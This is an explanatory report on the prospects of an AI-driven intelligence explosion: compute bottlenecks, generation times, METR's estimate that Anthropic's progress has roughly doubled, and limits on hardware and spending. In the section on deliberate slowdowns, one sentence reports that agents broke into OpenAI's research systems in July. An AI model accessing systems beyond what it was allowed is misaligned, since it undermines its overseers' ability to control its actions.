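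|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | No limit |

The value 0.7 comes from a study of American factories. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes researchers at Epoch AI who used it to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon fizzle out. Estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would cap the increase in research effort at between 2-fold and 100-fold.

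A ceiling on research effort is a serious problem for the loop because ideas keep getting harder to find. In the earlier example, r is 1.39 and software quality now doubles every 4.5 months. If labour suddenly became unlimited but research effort could rise only 5-fold, and progress sped up in proportion, the pace would fall back to near today's after about three doublings. Those doublings would take 5 months instead of 13.5. With a 32-fold ceiling, the pace would stay above today's for about seven doublings, and the company would make 2.6 years of progress in 7 months, which comes close to an intelligence explosion, though a brief one.

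### Estimates from AI companies' spending

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu also worked out what lasting acceleration on fixed chips would require. If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1. If σ is 1, r has to be above 2 when labour and compute have equal weight, and above 3 when labour has a third of the weight. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

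The method relies on how companies respond to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company then uses four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If the company keeps the same mix of chips and people however expensive people become, σ is 0.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They took staff numbers from a business database and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and salary websites. For compute prices, they used the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

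They then estimated σ in two ways. The first treats compute as the input researchers need, so a given amount is equally useful whatever the size of the company's models. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and divides research compute by training compute to find how many a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

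The two results disagree because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. Since compute was getting cheaper, this suggests that companies were using it to replace some of their researchers' work. But training runs grew so fast that the price of a single frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages, and companies that spend a larger share on something as it gets more expensive usually can't do without it.

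| Data or method | σ for labour and compute | σ for labour and frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The gap between the two columns remains in every check, but the more optimistic estimate is less secure than it first appears. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it from above the threshold to 0.89, which is below it.

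The weakest part of the data is the assumption of a fixed ratio between research compute and training compute. The estimates depend on changes over time, so using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true one stayed constant. But if companies shifted their spending between experiments and final training, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate for frontier-size experiments could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that companies could always run the same number of them. Companies may also have bought chips because larger models worked so well, regardless of the price of chips relative to staff. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

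### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

More efficient software would let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but it would also make the company's best models more powerful. If training methods became ten times more efficient, researchers could run ten times as many experiments at today's level of power. But if a useful experiment always had to use 1% as much compute as the largest training run, they could still run only a hundred experiments with the compute used for one such run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and that settling the question will take more data.

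Computing power may be less of a limit because researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will perform. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power of one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it increases the number of experiments only once. To change those conditions, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that the smallest useful test became an ever smaller fraction of the largest run.

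The history of the transformer partly supports both sides. A small test would have understated its value, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage already grew with size in networks with fewer than 30 million weights, so a careful researcher might have predicted its importance from small experiments.

Forethought also argues that if algorithmic progress depended on frontier-size experiments, it should have slowed already. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments of that size, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, though some of the measured improvement came only from using the same algorithms in larger models.

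Automated researchers could also get more from each experiment by designing tests more carefully, stopping unpromising ones early and speeding up the code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, has already cut the time needed to train an LLM by 1%. Larger savings are possible, but some have a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, perfect code could at most double its speed.

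Some advances hardly need large experiments. Engineers can check, without training a new model, that a faster program gives the same answers as the old one. They can also improve the tools an agent uses or the way it divides up a problem. Forethought argues that companies need only one route that avoids the compute bottleneck, because they can move their researchers to whichever route works best. That is a strong argument for a temporary acceleration, but a lasting acceleration would need a route that kept avoiding the bottleneck through many rounds of improvement.

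The estimates from the rest of the economy may also be a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, whereas automation might increase research labour a million-fold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. If they are right, a ceiling of 2 or even 5 is too low, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

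Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of compute would do little to stop an explosion early on but might well stop it later. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It also says, in a rough research note, that if σ were 1, the returns to research would be comfortably high enough for an explosion. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reaches a conflicting result with a calculation that gives compute two-thirds of the weight, where even the highest central estimate of r is well below the threshold. A σ near 1 would therefore mean that compute imposes no hard ceiling, but progress might still not keep accelerating.

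### How long each generation takes

Long training runs take months even with plenty of chips. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much this would hold back an automated workforce. Ord examines the question mathematically using the generation time, which is the time between one AI system and the next.

Ord compares the feedback loop to the howl that builds up when a microphone is too close to a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are usually too short to notice, but in AI research each one may last months. An equation that leaves them out can give the wrong answer.

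Ord proves that with steps of this kind, software quality can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and the total improvement has no upper limit. Suppose successive generations take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓, ¼ and so on. A thousand generations then take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14.4 years. The total time keeps rising without limit, so there is no mathematical singularity, however large the improvement in each generation. If the times halve instead, as in Solomonoff's model, there would be a singularity even if each generation added only the same small amount.

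In practice, generation times will eventually stop shrinking, so Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, each generation arrives sooner than the last and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate if each generation still brings the same percentage improvement. Finally, progress levels off as software approaches its limits.

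The top speed of the high-speed phase depends on how much each generation improves. Suppose the shortest possible generation is three months, the length of a long training run today. Software quality already doubles about every 4.5 months, so doubling it each generation would make progress only 1.5 times faster. To make progress ten times faster, each generation would have to improve the software about 100-fold, which is possible in principle but far more than companies achieve now.

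Some kinds of improvement are much quicker than others. An agent can rewrite its surrounding program in seconds, whereas people may need decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements early, because they change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps redesigning its tools without changing its underlying model might improve somewhat but is very unlikely to take off.

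Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its first stage of training. They might train it on new problems and use the better version for research while a larger successor is still in training. Eth and Davidson think workarounds could be enough to allow an explosion. Reasoning models offer some support for this view, because much of their improvement came from later training. But Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this approach can improve models.

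More efficient training would also help. If training became four times more efficient, a company could reproduce its current model in about three weeks instead of three months, or spend the full three months training a model with four times the effective compute. Shorter runs would reduce the time between generations, but each generation would improve less.

Ord points out that if automation made AI progress ten times faster and the pace then held steady, companies would still make a decade of progress every year. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, because a brief rise in the growth rate doesn't show where progress is heading. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

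### Tasks that people still have to do

Human work could also slow the loop. Any fixed amount of it limits the pace, though the limit keeps rising if AI keeps taking over the remaining work. But AI will probably help more with some parts of research than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts". If two necessary processes each use half of a company's compute and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that process's compute use to zero would only double the company's overall efficiency. The researchers expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new network designs. A company might then see a burst of progress that stalls until AI learns to improve the other parts too.

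Progress in several technologies at once might overcome these obstacles. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field speed up research in others. For instance, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let companies run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

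Two loops can accelerate together even when neither would alone. Suppose each 1% improvement in software raises the monthly gain in its quality by 0.7%. Software alone would then slow down in percentage terms, because the monthly gain must rise by 1% to keep pace with quality. Suppose hardware on its own behaves the same way, but a 1% improvement in either also raises the other's monthly gain by 0.4%. If both improve by 1%, each monthly gain rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, which is enough for acceleration. If improvements in one helped the other only half as much, the total would be 0.9% and both would slow down.

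With more technologies, the effects go into a table with a row and a column for each technology. Cunningham and colleagues give the exact condition, which is that growth accelerates if the table's largest eigenvalue is above 1. This eigenvalue, which is 1.1 in the example, measures how strongly the most self-reinforcing combination of improvements feeds back into itself.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When they automated all software research but only 5% of research in other sectors, the model reached a singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation did not change this result, as long as AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Linked loops could also get around the compute bottleneck, because the supply of chips would no longer be fixed. Even with σ at 0.5, doubling compute would double the most that unlimited labour could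 achieve.

The result shows that such an explosion is possible in principle, but it is weak evidence that one will happen within six years. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much those tasks would hold back the rest. Ord thinks growth equations like this model's make a singularity look easier to reach than it is, because they leave out the generation time. The omission matters most for hardware, because a better chip design can't help run more AI researchers until a factory has made the chips.

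## How far AI has already sped up AI research

The arguments about bottlenecks are mostly theoretical, but AI companies now have records that show whether their progress has accelerated. METR's study of Anthropic is the most detailed outside look at these records so far.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At Anthropic's invitation, METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for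 such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

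The choice of method affects the estimate as much as statistical noise does. Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Bot Mutiny reports that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.9 is probably an exaggeration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

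A single jump can also look like acceleration. Anthropic introduced a more powerful family of models, Mythos, during the period, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who saw only the public models could attribute all of the apparent acceleration to that step. Scores for unreleased models make this explanation much harder to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, which would make the acceleration real but smaller than it looks without the jump.

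METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Its researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a short summary. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, but they cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

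Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. A confidential version of the report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than twofold plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR used figures from the confidential version to calculate a 1.97-fold speed-up from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

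Many forecasters had expected much less. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes it less likely that the team found a doubling because it was looking for one.

### Earlier evidence from developers and task lengths

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers could use AI on some tasks and not on others. AI slowed them down by about 20% on average, yet they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The trial, which sceptics still cite, tested tools that are now far out of date, and METR had new data on how AI accelerates developers by the time of its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). But the developers' misjudgement of their own speed is still a good reason to distrust surveys that ask staff how much AI speeds them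 up.

Task lengths are also growing faster, at about tenfold a year compared with about threefold before 2024, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Even specialists underestimated how quickly AI would become able to do longer tasks. In January 2026, the best model measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, could complete about half of tasks that take people about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the measurement was becoming unreliable, because METR had so few very long tasks. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

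Doubling the length of task that AI can complete does not always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early doublings in the chart therefore required less improvement than recent ones.

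In November, METR added much longer tasks to its set, along with some that call for judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026)). In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is a normal part of AI research. METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). These results limit what we can infer from the study of Anthropic, because that study's estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks.

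### What the companies measure

By Anthropic's figures, AI was completing 26% of the company's research work in August with only high-level supervision. Mowshowitz reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data and found that Claude would lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But AI's share of the work doesn't measure its share of the progress. When AI makes a task easier, researchers do more of it, so AI's share of the work can rise quickly even if the extra work adds little. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to automate.

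In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

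The company also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the new figure means agents run for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human workday, often several at once, and does not mean that researchers get 3.1 times as much done. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach still adds a full workday to the total.

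The number of experiments is a closer measure of research progress. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's supply of chips had also grown, so AI can't account for the whole increase. Agents have clearly removed some delays. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because so few people came. But high-level planning was still a minimal share of what agents wrote, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

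OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, "The jagged frontier" (November 2026), found that agents' success varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the systems that run finished models. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

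Naam calculates from the same company's data that agents can handle tasks of only about 12 minutes. This differs from the 46% result mostly because Naam requires an 80% success rate. An agent that finishes nearly half of its afternoon-long tasks is very useful to a researcher who can check the results, but it could not run a project alone if each stage depended on the one before. Naam also finds that the length of task agents can handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

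Companies have also relied on staff surveys. Anthropic used one in a risk report in February. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and concluded that it offered little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

Every one of these measures can rise without faster progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends tracking several together, including how researchers divide their time and what share of the research budget goes to computing instead of people. If agents were taking over research, that share should rise, and people should spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to do with the results.

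### From lines of code to faster researchers

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as between 2021 and 2024. Researchers do many things besides writing code, so this does not make them eight times as productive. A simple economic model gives a better estimate. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that coding and other work contribute equally to their output:

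research output = √(code × other work)

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The overall gain in researchers' output hardly depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers spend less of their time coding, so each hour of coding must have become about 23 times as productive to yield eight times as much code. They then get about 2.7 times as much done. If code is a good replacement, they spend more of their time coding, so each hour need only be 4.8 times as productive to yield the same amount of code. They then get about 2.9 times as much done.

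The weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI-assisted code is 1.8 times as long for the same result, the speed-up falls to about 2.1. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. If code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly useless, the real increase in useful output is 2.7-fold and researchers are only about 1.6 times as fast.

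Longer code probably does not explain most of the recent rise in Anthropic's output per contributor, which went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so its code would have had to keep getting longer for the same work. The model also leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. A speed-up of somewhat more than twofold is therefore a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, but it rests on one company's count of lines of code.

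### Why a doubled pace could mean tenfold faster researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the pace of progress. She estimates that if AI has doubled that pace, it must have made researchers about ten times faster. She did not work on METR's study or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate depends on four assumptions.

The first is that AI caused the whole doubling, and that the benchmark index is a fair measure of effective compute.

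The second concerns how much progress comes from software. Effective compute depends on both chips and algorithms, and AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to have doubled. Suppose chips and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If chips still contribute one, algorithms must contribute three, or three times as much as before, to raise the total from two to four. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the progress, they need to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

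Third, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so research effort is the square root of their product. With no extra compute, making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take about 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra widens this range to 4 to 9 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The fourth assumption is that ideas get harder to find. After several months at the faster pace, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas than they otherwise would have, so they need still more help to keep up that pace. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 for this reason.

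Cotra uses "ten times faster" to mean that researchers live through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. That would help much more than having ten times as many researchers, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's second and third assumptions to different values of that estimate, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find. The lower figure in each range applies if algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, and the higher figure applies if they supplied half.

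| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.15–1.2 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.4–2.8 | 5.5–7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest of the alternative analyses) | 3.9–4.8 | 15–23 |

The estimate from lines of code fits the second row best. By the same reasoning, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This does not refute Cotra, since the code figures are from several months earlier and leave out everything else AI does for researchers. She also notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, but the 2025 trial discredited people's reports of their own speed.

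The allowance for harder ideas may be too small. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year, and research effort also had to triple every year to keep that up, so that *r* is 1. At 2.5 times the old pace, software improves 2.5-fold in four months instead of 1.4-fold. Research effort must then be a further 1.7 times higher to offset the extra difficulty, which requires 3 times as much labour. The required speed-up would therefore rise from about 6 to about 19 in four months. Either researchers have become much faster than even Cotra thinks, or ideas are not getting harder that quickly, or progress has not doubled.

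### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

If faster researchers build better models, those models should make the researchers faster still. Cotra argues that if this speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simple series shows how that could happen. From October 2025 to October 2026, Anthropic made about two years of progress at its former pace. If the pace doubled each time the company made another two years' worth, the next two years' worth would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and so on. These periods add up to twelve months, so the series would end in October 2027.

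The series holds only if the pace keeps doubling. If AI has instead raised the pace once, from one steady rate to another, the next two years' worth of progress will take a full year, like the last. The 1.9 figure is an average rate since October 2025, so it doesn't show which case is true. Scores from the next few models will be much more informative.

Training time would limit the speedup even if the feedback were strong enough. By mid-2027, the steps in the series are shorter than the three months that a long training run can take. If no step could take less than three months, progress would level off at about four times the 2026 pace. That would still bring three years of progress in nine months, which is close to an intelligence explosion, but it would not bring superintelligence by October.

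A shortage of chips for experiments could stop the compounding earlier. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Acceleration could also slow if models get better at programming and mathematics but still cannot design a useful test of an AI system. Researchers would then spend more and more of their time on the tasks that AI does badly, and further gains in programming would help them less.

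### Whether progress now sustains its own acceleration

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that even the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agrees the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

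Doubling the pace of AI research would not necessarily set off an explosion. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues published in July 2026, progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips only if better AI more than offsets the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If *s* is the fraction of that rising difficulty that better AI offsets, the threshold is 1, as with Naam's measure of loop strength.

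When *s* is below 1, AI still raises the pace, but the pace settles at a new steady rate as long as companies keep adding people and chips as before:

new pace = old pace ÷ (1 − *s*)

Naam estimates that the strength of the loop, *s*, is between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires an *s* of 0.5. METR's main estimate of 1.9 implies an *s* of about 0.47, and the estimate of 1.4 for all developers implies 0.29. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, the 1.9 estimate implies an *s* of about 0.38.

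These figures suggest that the feedback is considerably stronger than Naam thinks but still well below the threshold. They are rough because the formula assumes a steady pace. The true value of *s* is higher if the latest models have not yet had their full effect on research, and lower if part of the acceleration was a one-off gain from Mythos.

The value of *s* also changes as AI takes over more of the work. If AI raised *s* by half, from 0.5 to 0.75, progress would go from twice the old pace to four times. Raising it by half from 0.1 to 0.15 would hardly be noticeable. An approach to the threshold could therefore look slow for years and then very fast, and a company that had only just doubled its pace might have less time left than its distance from the threshold suggests.

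### Slowing down on purpose

All of this assumes that companies want to go as fast as possible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

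The postponement would probably have a small effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

OpenAI's experience in the summer helps explain how a long pause can cause such a short delay. After agents broke into its research systems in July, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. In August it placed further restrictions on its newest model, Astra. The number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers moved other projects onto the freed chips, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI concludes that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". To slow down by six weeks, a company would have to limit what researchers do with the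 idle chips as well as postpone the training run.

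## How far hardware and scaling can go

AI companies have so far relied on growth in computing power that they can't sustain forever. If that growth slowed before AI could automate research, further progress would have to come mostly from software. Economic limits, which depend on factories, power stations and money, could arrive within a few years, but the limits set by physics are much further away.

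### What more compute buys

A scaling law shows how much a model gains from extra compute. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, along with a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. The 1.69 is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few weights, and the third is that from having too little text.

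With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.074 and the third is 0.094, so better training could remove at most 0.168. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would still have the 0.094, which is why companies increase both. Halving the second term takes 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the third takes 11.9 times as much text. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so halving the removable error requires about 91 times as much compute. Halving it again takes another 91 times as much, or about 8,300 times the original amount.

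If a company always balances weights and text in the best way, the formula reduces to one about compute, *C*, where *a* is a constant:

L = 1.69 + a × C^(−0.15)

With an exponent of 0.15, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the removable error. Other studies have found smaller exponents. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as much compute removes 21% of the removable error, and halving that error takes about 1,000 times as much compute.

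Companies have been able to meet these compute requirements because their supply of compute has grown so quickly. A 91-fold increase takes 2.8 years at the recent growth rate of 5-fold a year, but would take almost five years at 2.5-fold a year.

Models can also improve for reasons other than scale. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A new training method seems to have more than doubled the pace. But within each period, compute grew exponentially while scores rose roughly linearly, so scaling alone gives little reason to expect an explosion.

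### How fast compute and spending are growing

Epoch AI also tracks the growth of hardware and spending in two running collections, *AI data centers* and *Data Insights*.

| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train a frontier language model | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training it | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
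| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 6 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

Training runs have grown much faster than chip production. Companies have managed this partly by training for longer and partly by using a larger share of the world's chips, and neither can continue indefinitely.

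Training times for frontier models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods and still finish first. If the trend continues, frontier runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If run times then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once, if they could get them.

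The largest AI developers still have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

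OpenAI's computing power was growing about 4-fold a year while the world's total grew 3-fold. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of that total between them and both kept growing at OpenAI's rate, their share would double every two and a half years and reach about 80% by the end of 2030. If their rivals grew as quickly, five developers that started with 45% between them would need every AI chip in the world by the autumn of 2028.

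After that, the leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply, which depends on spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, and each dollar has bought 49% more performance every year. Together, these rates multiply the supply by about 2.5 a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip output.

Total investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers could no longer increase their share of total compute, investment would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. That would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much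 faster.

Epoch AI expects spending to be the most important limit some time in the next few years, but it doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly. Even if spending stopped growing, companies would keep adding chips to their stock, and each year's chips would be better value than the last.

Money could run short earlier. In June, Epoch AI calculated that by the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to invest more than their businesses brought in. They would then have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. But an Epoch AI study of Anthropic in August found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

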